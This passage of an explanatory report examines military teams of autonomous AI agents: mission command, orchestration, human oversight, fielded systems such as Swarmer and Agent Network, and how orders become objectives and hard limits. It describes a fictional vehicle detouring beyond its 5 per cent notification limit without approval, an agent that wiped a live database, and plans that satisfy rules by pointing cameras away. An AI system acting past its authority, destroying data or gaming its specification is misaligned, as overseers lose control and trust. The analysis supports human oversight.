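# Teams of autonomous AI agents under high-level mission goals: coordination, learning and human oversight in military operations

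## What is a team of agents with a mission goal?

A military team of autonomous agents is a group of uncrewed vehicles or computer programs that receives one mission from a person and decides among its members how to carry it out. Armed forces want such teams partly because radio links fail or are jammed in war, when a machine that needs constant instruction is of little use, and partly because one person can attend to only a limited number of machines at once. Most of the public evidence comes from simulations, field trials and programme documents, which usually describe what the sponsor hopes to get.

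An *agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without step-by-step instruction. A *team* is several agents that pursue one shared mission and adjust to one another, so twelve drones doing unrelated tasks are not a team. A *mission goal* specifies the result a person wants, with its limits, timing and priorities, but not the steps to reach it. The *supervisor* is the person who gives the team its goal, watches it and can intervene. *Delegation* means giving the team authority to make a class of decisions within stated limits.

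### Three ways to direct twelve vehicles

Suppose an officer has twelve uncrewed aircraft and must find a missile launcher somewhere in a valley before dark.

She can have each aircraft piloted remotely. That takes twelve pilots, or fewer pilots who switch between aircraft, and every aircraft needs a working link and a live picture.

She can instead divide the valley into twelve strips and assign one to each aircraft, which then steers itself. One person can manage this, but if aircraft seven goes down, its strip stays unsearched until she notices and redraws the plan.

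Or she can give all twelve a single goal, to find the launcher before dark while staying west of the river and not flying over the village. The aircraft divide the valley among themselves. When aircraft seven goes down, they divide it again, and if one detects fresh vehicle tracks, others move over to help.

The main difference is that a person deals with surprises under the first two arrangements, while the team mostly deals with them under the third. The third demands less of the officer's attention, but she may no longer know why aircraft four is where it is. Her mistakes can also do more damage, since a badly worded goal can spoil twelve searches instead of the one that a badly drawn strip would spoil. She can also mix the methods, for instance by giving the team a goal and then having a pilot take over one aircraft for a closer look.

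### Mission command, and how far it fits machines

Armies have long faced a version of this problem with human subordinates. Their answer is *mission command*, a doctrine in which commanders order a result and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted orders to contain the principal objective and the specific missions, and to leave the tactical details to subordinates. The manual's American example is General Grant's 1864 letter to General Sherman, which set out the work to do and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman replied with a plan, which let Grant check whether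 Sherman had understood him.

Such orders depend on the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan fails. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), commanders direct "what" and "why", and subordinates devise "how". The Army and the Air Force both recognize that subordinates can have too much freedom. The Army keeps tight control over the flight and landing of an air assault and relaxes it for a pursuit. The Air Force warns that delegating too much authority can produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations, and that delegating too little may lead a subordinate to exceed it.

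Much of this carries over to machines, including the reasons for delegating and the form of the order. No single person knows enough, or decides fast enough, to make every choice in a battle. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the form of the order with a fictional case in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly concealed one, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust on the track then slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, and it handles this alone. Later a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour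 anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working much as it would between people. Read literally, however, the order only required the vehicle to send a message and a recommendation. It did not require the vehicle to wait for an answer, or specify what to do if no answer could come, yet the narrative treats 5 per cent as a limit on the vehicle's authority. A human driver would probably settle the matter from training and common sense, and few commanders would be surprised by the result. We cannot learn from a fictional case whether a machine would settle it the same way. The older German doctrine adds to the problem because it required leaders to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even if that meant violating earlier directives. Commanders may well want this from a trusted captain but not from a vehicle whose reading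 of their intent they cannot predict.

The analogy does not hold for trust. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, calls mission command "a management of trust" in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). In the Army's view, that trust is mutual and grows out of shared experience, character and personal example. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle that has performed well in tests, but the vehicle does not trust the commander. The Association of the United States Army, which published a paper by the security scholar Robert Bunker, quotes him as writing that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", and that mission command concerns only humans waging war.

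Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on Bunker, assess whether each principle of the doctrine applies to machines. They conclude that mutual trust does not apply, that competence and risk acceptance do, and that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply in part, depending on how complicated the situation is. Their conclusion about risk acceptance looks too generous. A machine can estimate a risk and act on the estimate, but accepting a risk in the Army's sense includes answering for the outcome. Under Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates remain accountable to them for how they use that authority. If the subordinate is a machine, the commander can still delegate authority and is still responsible, but there is no subordinate who can be held accountable.

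### Teams of vehicles and teams of software

The aircraft in the valley are one kind of team. The other kind consists of software agents that plan, analyse or advise. One agent might gather reports, another draft courses of action and a third check the draft for errors. The U.S. Army's *Mission command on semi automatic* describes an Army research centre's interest in aids of this second kind, which would help users plan, monitor and make decisions.

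People often confuse the two families, partly because the vocabulary is loose. The Forge's *Autonomous systems Auftragstaktik and governance*, an Australian defence article, says writers often mislabel uncrewed systems as robots and automatic systems as autonomous. Some programmes also mix the two. In 2026 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, opened a programme called DICE on decentralised teams of AI agents. In DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026), one questioner asked whether "agents" meant drones that form their own teams, robots under central direction, or software that books flights and hotels. DARPA referred the questioner to the solicitation. Its other answers say that large AI models serve as the agents' "brains", that a robotics perspective is welcome, and that experiments on physical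 vehicles are out of scope.

The distinction matters because the two families fail differently. An aircraft has limited fuel and range, and its collisions are easy to notice. A software agent can be copied in seconds, and it typically fails by producing a plausible false statement that the next agent treats as fact. A trial in which twelve drones share out a search area is therefore weak evidence that twelve language models can write a sound operations plan, and vice versa. A team that only advises can also do harm. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a program that only combines sensor data into one picture still influences the commander's decisions. The two families can also work together, with software agents drafting a plan that vehicles then carry out.

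### One planner or none

Either kind of team needs a way to divide the work. An *orchestrator* is a central program that turns the goal into tasks, assigns them to agents and collects the results. In *decentralised coordination*, the agents divide the work and settle conflicts by exchanging messages, without a central planner.

In the earlier example, when aircraft seven is lost, an orchestrator, a program at the ground station, registers the loss, compares the fuel and position of the other eleven, and sends aircraft eight to search strip seven. Without an orchestrator, the neighbouring aircraft detect that seven has stopped transmitting, share their fuel levels, and the one best placed takes the strip. If a ridge blocks messages between aircraft six and aircraft eight, both may search strip seven, or each may leave it to the other. An orchestrator would have prevented this as long as its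 own links worked, but if the ground station stops transmitting, all the aircraft lose their planner at once.

DARPA argues for decentralisation in its call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026). It describes central orchestration as a single point of failure and a bottleneck, because information has to reach the centre before a revised plan can go out. It adds that if the orchestrator is an AI model, a growing mission eventually exceeds what the model can take into account at once. DARPA is making the case for a new programme it sponsors, and an earlier DARPA solicitation acknowledged a drawback. In a passage quoted by C4ISRNET, that solicitation described local decision-making as "less informed and suboptimal", though fast and easy to extend to more machines.

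In practice, there is a lot of middle ground. Prospective bidders asked DARPA about groups with local leaders but no overall leader, and about groups in which one agent spontaneously becomes the coordinator. DARPA ruled out neither. How much the person specifies is also a separate question from how the machines organise themselves, though the two are easily confused. An officer can give an orchestrator a broad mission goal, or she can give each aircraft a fixed strip and let the aircraft coordinate directly only to avoid collisions.

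### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight often use two terms. A person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for their approval at a certain decision, and *on the loop* if the machine proceeds while they watch and can step in.

The labels describe where a person sits in a procedure, not how much that person can change. An operator in the loop might receive a request every ten seconds, see a small blurred image with each, and approve nearly all of them. An operator on the loop might have a clear picture, five minutes' warning and a reliable way to call the aircraft back. The second operator has far more influence, although "in the loop" sounds stricter. Hepworth and colleagues collect more informative conditions from the literature on meaningful human control, the contested standard for human influence over weapons. The operator needs training, clear information,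 and the means and time to intervene. Testing must also have shown that the system behaves predictably, and a framework of accountability must cover the whole arrangement.

A person's role can also change during a single mission. In the story of the wounded soldier, the commander is in the loop when he chooses the route and on the loop when the vehicle reports that it is slowing down. Once the radio fails, he is neither in nor on the loop, and he learns of the detour only after it has begun. One of DARPA's questioners took "human in the loop" to mean something else, soldiers working alongside the AI agents as members of the team. These labels are usually less useful than a description of which decision the person can affect, with what information, and for how long.

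### From early agent research to CREATE

The idea is older than current AI models. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Control of Agent-Based Systems* describes an early project on teams of software agents for command and control, intended for special forces missions. The agents were to refine the objectives they received, divide the task according to their skills and learn to collaborate. The researchers assumed that communication would alternate between very plentiful and very scarce. Agents would agree on team and individual plans while they could communicate, then act separately and choose among contingency plans prepared in advance. The group's earlier results came from a simulated adversarial environment, and the military benefits were still only expected.

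DARPA's CREATE programme (Context Reasoning for Autonomous Teaming) went further in September 2019. Defense One's *DARPA to add reasoning to autonomous teams* reported that teams of autonomous systems at the time still needed a human to direct them, anticipate problems and decide when circumstances had changed. CREATE was to give small machines, such as drones, undersea vehicles and satellites, a machine-readable mission without explicit instructions. According to the programme's page, *CREATE*, mixed teams would pursue several unplanned goals at once without central control, using common knowledge, manuals and playbooks, and what they had learned from experience.

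The agency also wanted to "bound the cost of unintended adverse action or regret". In machine learning, regret has a technical meaning: the total shortfall between what an agent achieved and what the best available choices would have achieved. Over $T$ decisions it is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the agent received for decision $t$ and $r_t^*$ the reward for the best choice. DARPA's example, as C4ISRNET relates it, was a mild one, a team that surveys an area inefficiently and then finds a better way. The trouble is that a sum does not distinguish many small losses from one terrible loss. A thousand surveys that each fall 0.1 points short give a regret of 100. So do 999 perfect surveys and one in which an aircraft harms friendly troops, if the designers price that harm at 100 points. Keeping regret low is therefore a useful safeguard only if somebody has priced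 the worst outcomes sensibly beforehand.

DARPA saw a related difficulty with fixed prohibitions. In its solicitation, it considered commanders unlikely to foresee every safeguard a team might need while still leaving the team an interesting degree of autonomy. It therefore wanted CREATE to seek a balance between hard-coded and context-dependent safeguards. The first phase called for feasibility studies, and the second for refined methods in simulation or on existing hardware. DARPA's page for the programme now lists it as complete and gives its aims but no results.

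DARPA's 2026 programme page for *DICE* describes the same goal of keeping decentralised agents aligned with the commander's intent over long missions. DARPA is again funding basic theory, which suggests, but does not prove, that CREATE left the central problem open. DICE will demonstrate its methods only in simulation, and real-world deployment is outside its scope.

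## Which such teams exist today?

DARPA's DICE programme will stay in simulation, but a few teams have already worked outside simulation, and small groups of drones have fought in Ukraine. Most of the rest is contests, launches and plans. Sponsors and journalists call much of it "swarming", a word that people apply to almost any large number of drones in the air at once. A better test, as in the valley search, is whether the other aircraft change what they do when one goes down or finds something. Aircraft that each only fly their own route or keep their place in a formation are not a team.

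### Strike groups in Ukraine

The best-documented combat use is of software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US company. In a typical mission, according to The Decoder, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. A person marks the area and authorises the attack. The drones then decide among themselves which one strikes and when, and if one fails, others take over its task. This passes the test, but on a very small scale, because two armed drones have few tasks to divide.

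Most of the figures come from people with a stake in the result. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), one Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, normally with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once, tests had reached 25, and Swarmer was preparing a test with 100. The crew fell from nine people to three. Defense One (2025) also reported a crew of three (a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator) and suggested that ordinary soldiers might one day replace trained pilots. The smaller crew saves a lot of labour, but a typical mission with three drones still uses one person per drone.

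Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reported that Swarmer's software had been used in more than 82,000 combat missions, over 800 times the total for that officer's unit, but did not say how many involved more than one drone. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, later told AFP that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase", as Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* reported. Both statements can be true if most of the 82,000 missions were flown by single drones running Swarmer's software. Tsvok added that there was a lot he could not say, so his account is also incomplete. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that specialist outlets disagreed in the same way, with some reporting tests or isolated cases and others describing something more.

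Accounts also differ on what the person decides. Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, described two arrangements to AFP. In one, the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots take over to engage a target. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. The Decoder describes a looser arrangement, in which a person marks an area. If the operator marks only an area and it contains two trucks, something else has to choose between them. Swarmer maintains that humans approve strikes, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, but the public accounts do not make clear whether the operator approves an attack on an area or on a particular target within it.

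Larger groups will probably be harder than the jump from three to 25 suggests. SAN reported that early missions overloaded the drones' networks. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, a group of $n$ drones has

$$L=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links to maintain. Three drones need 3 links, eight need 28, 25 need 300 and 100 need 4,950. Designers can reduce this by having each drone talk only to its neighbours, at the price of slower and less complete information. After an interview with Swarmer, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, saw clear progress in software for collaborating drones but found nobody willing to predict when it would become common on the battlefield.

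### Two American demonstrations

The US military ran its first "Swarm Forge" experiment on 8 January 2026. Its video shows one "brain" drone leading three expendable attack drones, which hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*).

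Auterion's account is more plausible because it is more specific and comes from the firm that wrote the software, but the accounts differ on the most important decision in the exercise. The video is also poor evidence of coordination, because it would have looked the same if each of the three attackers had been assigned one of the three tanks before take-off. A better trial would have removed one attacker in flight to see whether the other two went for the most valuable tanks.

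*Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes a team of robots that APL and the Army Research Laboratory tasked with reaching a designated place without being seen. The robots began with limited knowledge of the terrain and threat locations. Their planning software represented the terrain as a graph of places joined by routes. It gave each route a penalty that rose with the risk of crossing it and its visibility to the enemy, so a long gully could have a lower penalty than a short road below a hill.

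The software then chose the robots' routes jointly by mixed-integer optimisation, which finds the best combination of choices when some are yes-or-no, such as whether a given robot takes a given track. The robots updated the plan as they learned more about the area, and they reached the objective undetected. In a second phase, robots patrolled an area and assessed battle damage, using an AI system that picked out information relevant to the mission and produced reports "with minimal human intervention".

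People set the objective, and the software chose the routes. It planned the robots' movements jointly and revised them on new information, so "team" fits better here than it does for Swarm Forge. The evidence is still thin. APL claims that the live demonstration "validated the robustness" of the technology, but its account doesn't give the number of robots or runs, or mention any failures. One successful demonstration shows that the method can work, but showing that it is robust would take many runs under varied conditions.

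### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology into the US military. On 13 January 2026 it opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) asked for software that would turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for any make of uncrewed vehicle. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who then led the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is close to a definition of a mission goal. The challenge runs in rounds called sprints. Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and those that fail a sprint are eliminated. DIU promised the best performers immediate follow-on contracts.

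The sample orders in DIU's guidance, which Breaking Defense quotes, are more modest. One is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". The five boats can obey without dividing any work, because the person has already decided where each should go. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses a certain line. This leaves more to the software, which has to judge what a threat is, but each vehicle can still carry out the order alone. Breaking Defense thinks voice control is probably the biggest challenge, since AI still handles speech worse than text. It also sees a difficulty closer to teamwork, which is that the software must produce a detailed plan for several kinds of vehicle, such as drones that fly cover for robot boats, and then revise it without stopping to ask for instructions.

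DIU also wants the software to work when links fail. It asks for a realistic display of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". Without such a display, an operator who sees twelve green icons would tend to assume that she can recall all twelve aircraft, when four of them may have lost contact ten minutes ago.

Most public information about the entrants in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two companies selected by the Pentagon. Its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, not fly the drones, integrate weapons or handle targeting. DroneDJ (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Applied Intuition leads a bid that OpenAI supports. SpaceX and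 its subsidiary xAI are also competing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal, which does not mean it was selected, while negotiating with the department over limits on military use of its models.

Several defence officials share OpenAI's preference for a narrow role. The Decoder reports that they told Bloomberg generative AI should translate commands, not control how drones behave. Translation is harder to separate from control than it sounds. For the boats to follow the order to wait unless a threat crosses the line, someone or something must turn "threat" into a rule, such as any vessel that approaches faster than 20 knots. If the language model writes that rule, it partly determines when the boats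 will move, even though it never steers them.

By November 2026 the department was still describing the contest as under way. Evaluators test each entry live for whether it lightens the operator's workload and can integrate a range of vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov. DIU's January guidance had foreseen stages over about six months. The department plans to publish results only after the competition ends. Until then, outsiders cannot know how many vehicles one person directed, how often the software misread an order, or which entrants remain. The two reported criteria would not show how often orders were misread, because software that misunderstands an order can still lighten the operator's workload until she notices the error.

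DIU is already planning other purchases on the assumption that the orchestrator will work. The desired attributes in its contest for armed drone boats include compatibility with the orchestrator and human control over arming, firing and aborting, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems*. A later round, planned for spring 2027 with up to $20 million in prizes, will focus on "multi-domain swarm orchestration", according to The Vanguard USA's *DIU SWAP-USV Sprint 2 seeks USVs that can shoot down drones*.

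### Agent Network

Agent Network is software that the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, unveiled on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The named contractors are Palantir, which already supplies the department's main targeting software, and the smaller firm Lumbra. The department uses the word "launched", but it also promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so work on the tool seems to be starting rather than finished. The department does not give an error rate or the number of agents or users.

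The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. But the agents determine which reports matter, what they mean and which options commanders see. For example, a commander might see three options, all of them strikes, because no agent proposed waiting an hour for a better picture. She would still make the decision, but from a list the software made. In January, a department strategy reported by Breaking Defense had given the project a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that runs it should itself count as a weapon system.

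It is also unclear whether Agent Network is a team. The department calls it an interoperable network of agents, which means they can exchange data. Agents that each watch one intelligence feed and raise alarms would not be a team unless they also acted on each other's findings, for example if the agent that reads radio intercepts found a convoy and the one that handles satellite images started looking for it. The announcement does not describe such coordination.

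Outside observers disagree about whether agents can do this work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, doubts that they can. He argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the fragment of text it reads or writes, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. Even if he is right, agents may still be able to do the work, because they can pass heavy calculations to ordinary software and his argument does not show that sorting intelligence reports exceeds the limit.

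Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, though his claim was about speed, not accuracy. He also cited a company whose agent wiped a live database. The most worrying comment came from an intelligence security official inside the department who has no direct role in Agent Network. The official described enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Defense One reported that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. One anonymous official is weak evidence, though this one had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

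Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that results from rigorous tests of AI agents can meet every procedural requirement and still fail to support conclusions about how the agents will behave once fielded.

### Large formations and drone wingmen

Ordinary American practice falls far short of this. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, a US Army general described formations of uncrewed systems "operating one-to-one, not networked, not under common control". Such formations would not count as teams, however many drones they included. The general blamed the way the Army had divided its purchasing among separate offices, which left units to connect the machines themselves.

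In Chinese demonstrations of one operator directing many drones, the claim is the number of drones per operator, which can be high without any coordination among the drones. A commercial light show also flies hundreds of drones from one console, but a program computes every path beforehand, and when one drone drops out, the others leave a gap in the picture. To show coordination, a demonstration would have to change the task in flight or remove some of the drones, preferably under jamming, and let someone other than the sponsor record how the remaining drones responded. DARPA's OFFSET field exercises also gave one person large groups of vehicles, but they provide evidence mainly about how much a supervisor can handle.

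The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are drone wingmen meant to fly with crewed fighters. "Collaborative" could describe anything from a remotely controlled weapon carrier, which holds its position and releases a missile when the pilot says so, to a member of a team, which notices a radar, tells the other wingmen and moves to jam it while they attack. The programme is still spending on research and development. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that in June 2026 the committee proposed cutting nearly $137 million of that spending, but the budget doesn't show how much the aircraft can do as a team.

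### A command that does not exist yet

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, MeriTalk reported. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, top-level headquarters that each cover a region or a kind of task, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Project Agincourt, the effort to create it, has a deadline of 1 October 2027. The new command would support the regional commands, according to Ryan's summary of Hegseth's memorandum, so it would affect the teams mainly through money, people and equipment.

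An office for unmanned systems leads the project. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* made it the single integrator of all the department's unmanned and autonomous programmes, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that swarming software would move under it. Owen West heads both the office and DIU, which launched the orchestrator contest. His deputy at DIU, Max Strasiser, has publicly praised the orchestrator for putting the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". The people who will choose what to buy are therefore among those promoting it, which is a good reason to publish the contest's results.

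The president can create a combatant command under existing law without Congress's approval but must notify Congress within 60 days, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation, and without them the command would have much less control over what the services buy.

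Congress is divided over whether to create a separate command for autonomous systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would authorise one, MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported in June. By December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, support for the command in the final bill looked tenuous, even as a new Pentagon memo set a target of early January for plans to name its leader. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up money is to come from a separate budget bill whose passage is also in doubt.

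West and Strasiser have promised in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter sets no date for operational testing to begin. Meanwhile, the Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. That fiscal year starts on the day the command is due. If testing runs late, the Army will have to either miss its deadline or field systems without the test results, and the letter does not specify which it should do.

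| System | Status | Who gives the goal | What the machines decide | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's software, Ukraine | Small-scale combat use; officially in testing | Operator marks an area or selects a target and authorises the attack | Which drone strikes and when; who replaces a lost drone | Moderate: an officer's figures, company claims and press reports |
| Swarm Forge | One experiment, January 2026 | One operator designated targets, according to Auterion | Details of the attack | Weak: a short official video and the contractor's account |
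| APL robot team | Live demonstration | People set the destination | Routes, changes of plan, content of damage reports | Weak to moderate: the developer's account, without counts |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Contest with live tests | One operator, by voice, text or touch | How an order becomes a plan for the vehicles | Weak: aims and criteria, no published results |
| Agent Network | Launched June 2026; performance undisclosed | Commanders and their staffs | Which findings and options to present | Weak: official description only |
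| Collaborative combat aircraft | In development | Intended to work with crewed fighters | Not clear from budget documents | Weak on autonomy |
| Chinese mass-drone displays | Demonstrations | One operator | Possibly nothing, if the paths are preset | Weak: numbers alone do not show coordination |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for October 2027 | Not a team; would support regional commanders | None | Good on the plan, none on performance |

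## How does a commander's goal become machine tasks?

Before launch, software has to turn a commander's order into numbers, limits and tasks that the vehicles can act on, and settle many points that the commander left open.

Suppose a commander has eight uncrewed aircraft and four uncrewed surface vessels. She tells them to watch 40 km of coast for six hours, report fast boats within two minutes, keep radio use low and stay out of a fishing zone. A human crew would understand this order well enough to start, but software must first extract its parts, build an objective with hard limits, break the work into tasks, check that the vehicles can do them, and read the plan back to her. It releases the plan only after she approves.

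### Filling in the order

The Pentagon's orchestrator contest calls for orders that express effects, constraints, timing and priorities. Those four headings are a reasonable way to organize the order for the coast watch.

| Heading | What she ordered | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Watch 40 km of coast; report fast boats | How often a vehicle must look at each stretch; how fast is "fast" |
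| Constraints | Stay out of the fishing zone; keep radio use low | Whether aircraft may fly over the zone; how many messages count as "low" |
| Timing | Six hours; reports within two minutes | Whether the two minutes start when a boat arrives or when a vehicle detects it |
| Priorities | None | Whether following one boat matters more than watching the rest of the coast |

The software must either ask about each item in the right-hand column or decide it alone. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a spacecraft planner that instructs its language model to fill in only what the command explicitly supports and leave the other fields blank. The blanks show which questions to ask. For their tests, the researchers fixed the intended mission first and then generated a command from templates, so they knew the right answer exactly. But templated commands are tidier than the orders an officer gives over a bad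 radio connection.

Orders also imply tasks that nobody states. In an example from *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a unit that must seize an area also has to secure the route to it. On the coast, the implied tasks include refuelling, replacing aircraft that break down, and getting all twelve vehicles home.

People misread orders too. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) recounts a field experiment in which company commanders had to respond to unexpected changes using their battalion commander's orders. The battalion commanders thought the response matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and six of those 17 were poor matches. How long a pair had worked together made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about the meaning of terms such as "delay". A machine that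 translates orders into tasks could therefore make mistakes and still do as well as a person, though a fair comparison would have to give both the same orders.

### Scores and hard limits

The software needs a way to compare plans. A weighted objective is a single score that adds up the things the commander cares about, each multiplied by its importance. For the coast watch it could be

$$J=w_G\,G+w_R\,R,$$

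where $G$ is the average gap, in minutes, between two looks at the same stretch of coast, $R$ is the number of routine radio messages per hour, and $w_G$ and $w_R$ are the weights. The software looks for the plan with the lowest $J$.

Suppose plan A leaves 4 minutes between looks at the coast and uses 60 messages an hour, while plan B leaves 6 minutes and uses 20 messages. With a weight of 1 on minutes and 0.1 on messages, A scores 10 and B scores 8, and B wins because the lower score is better. If the weight on messages drops to 0.02, A scores 5.2 and B scores 6.4, so A wins. The commander only asked for "low" radio use, so whoever sets that weight partly decides how often the team looks at the coast.

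A weighted objective suits trade-offs like this one, but it is a bad way to express prohibitions. If entering the fishing zone carries a 5-point penalty, the software will choose plans that enter it whenever doing so improves the rest of the score by more than 5. The ban on entering the zone and the two-minute deadline should therefore be hard limits, which every acceptable plan must respect whatever its score.

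Stating priorities seems to help people as well. In an experiment that Holder reviews, statements of intent that spelled out priorities such as risk and cost produced better shared understanding and more adaptability than statements that prescribed a course of action. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes how an operator could use weights during a mission. In its example, a ground robot assigned to watch a bridge falls behind schedule, so the operator raises the importance of timeliness and then judges the software's revised plan.

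### Writing down the plan

A score ranks plans but does not contain the steps. One way to write those down is a *hierarchical task network*, a set of recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones until each is something a vehicle can do. The coast watch might break down like this:

- Watch the coast
  - Patrol each stretch: fly there, sweep it, repeat
  - Deal with each fast boat: confirm its speed, report it, keep it in view
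  - Keep enough vehicles on station: send a replacement, bring the old vehicle home, refuel it

An officer can read the tree easily, and each small task stays attached to the larger task that explains it. The tree doesn't specify which aircraft takes which stretch, and the planner can only use recipes that somebody wrote. If a boat stops and drops something into the water, and no recipe covers that, the planner can't plan a response. In their basic form, these networks also lack exact times and a way to choose between two workable plans.

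A *behaviour tree* controls what one vehicle does from moment to moment. The vehicle's software checks the branches in order of priority, usually many times a second, and acts on the first one that applies. For aircraft four, the tree could be: if fuel is below the reserve, go home; otherwise, if a fast boat is in view, report it and follow it; otherwise, patrol. The aircraft reacts quickly when something changes, but a simple tree does not plan ahead. Aircraft four will follow a boat until its own fuel runs down to the reserve, even if nobody is left to watch its stretch, unless the designers added a branch to prevent this.

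*Temporal logic* expresses requirements over time. A version called signal temporal logic can handle exact deadlines and measured quantities such as speed. If "fast" means more than 25 knots, the reporting rule for a boat $b$ is

$$\Box_{[0,\,21600]}\big((\text{seen}_b\wedge v_b>25)\rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,\,120]}\,\text{reported}_b\big).$$

The square means "at every moment", the diamond means "at some moment", and the brackets give time windows in seconds. The formula means that whenever a vehicle sees boat $b$ during the six hours and the boat is moving at more than 25 knots, a report on it reaches the commander within the next 120 seconds. The fishing-zone rule, $\Box(x_i\notin Z)$, means that the position $x_i$ of vehicle $i$ is never inside the zone $Z$.

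Because the reporting rule is precise, its gaps are easier to spot. A team that points all its cameras inland satisfies the rule, because no vehicle ever sees a boat. The designers need a further rule that some vehicle looks at each stretch at set intervals. The formula also omits the reason for the deadline, and if the software only tests whether a plan satisfies the formula, a report that is one second late counts the same as no report at all. A practical system would probably combine these methods, with a task tree for the steps, formulas for the hard limits, a score to choose among the remaining plans, and behaviour trees on the vehicles.

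### Can twelve vehicles do it?

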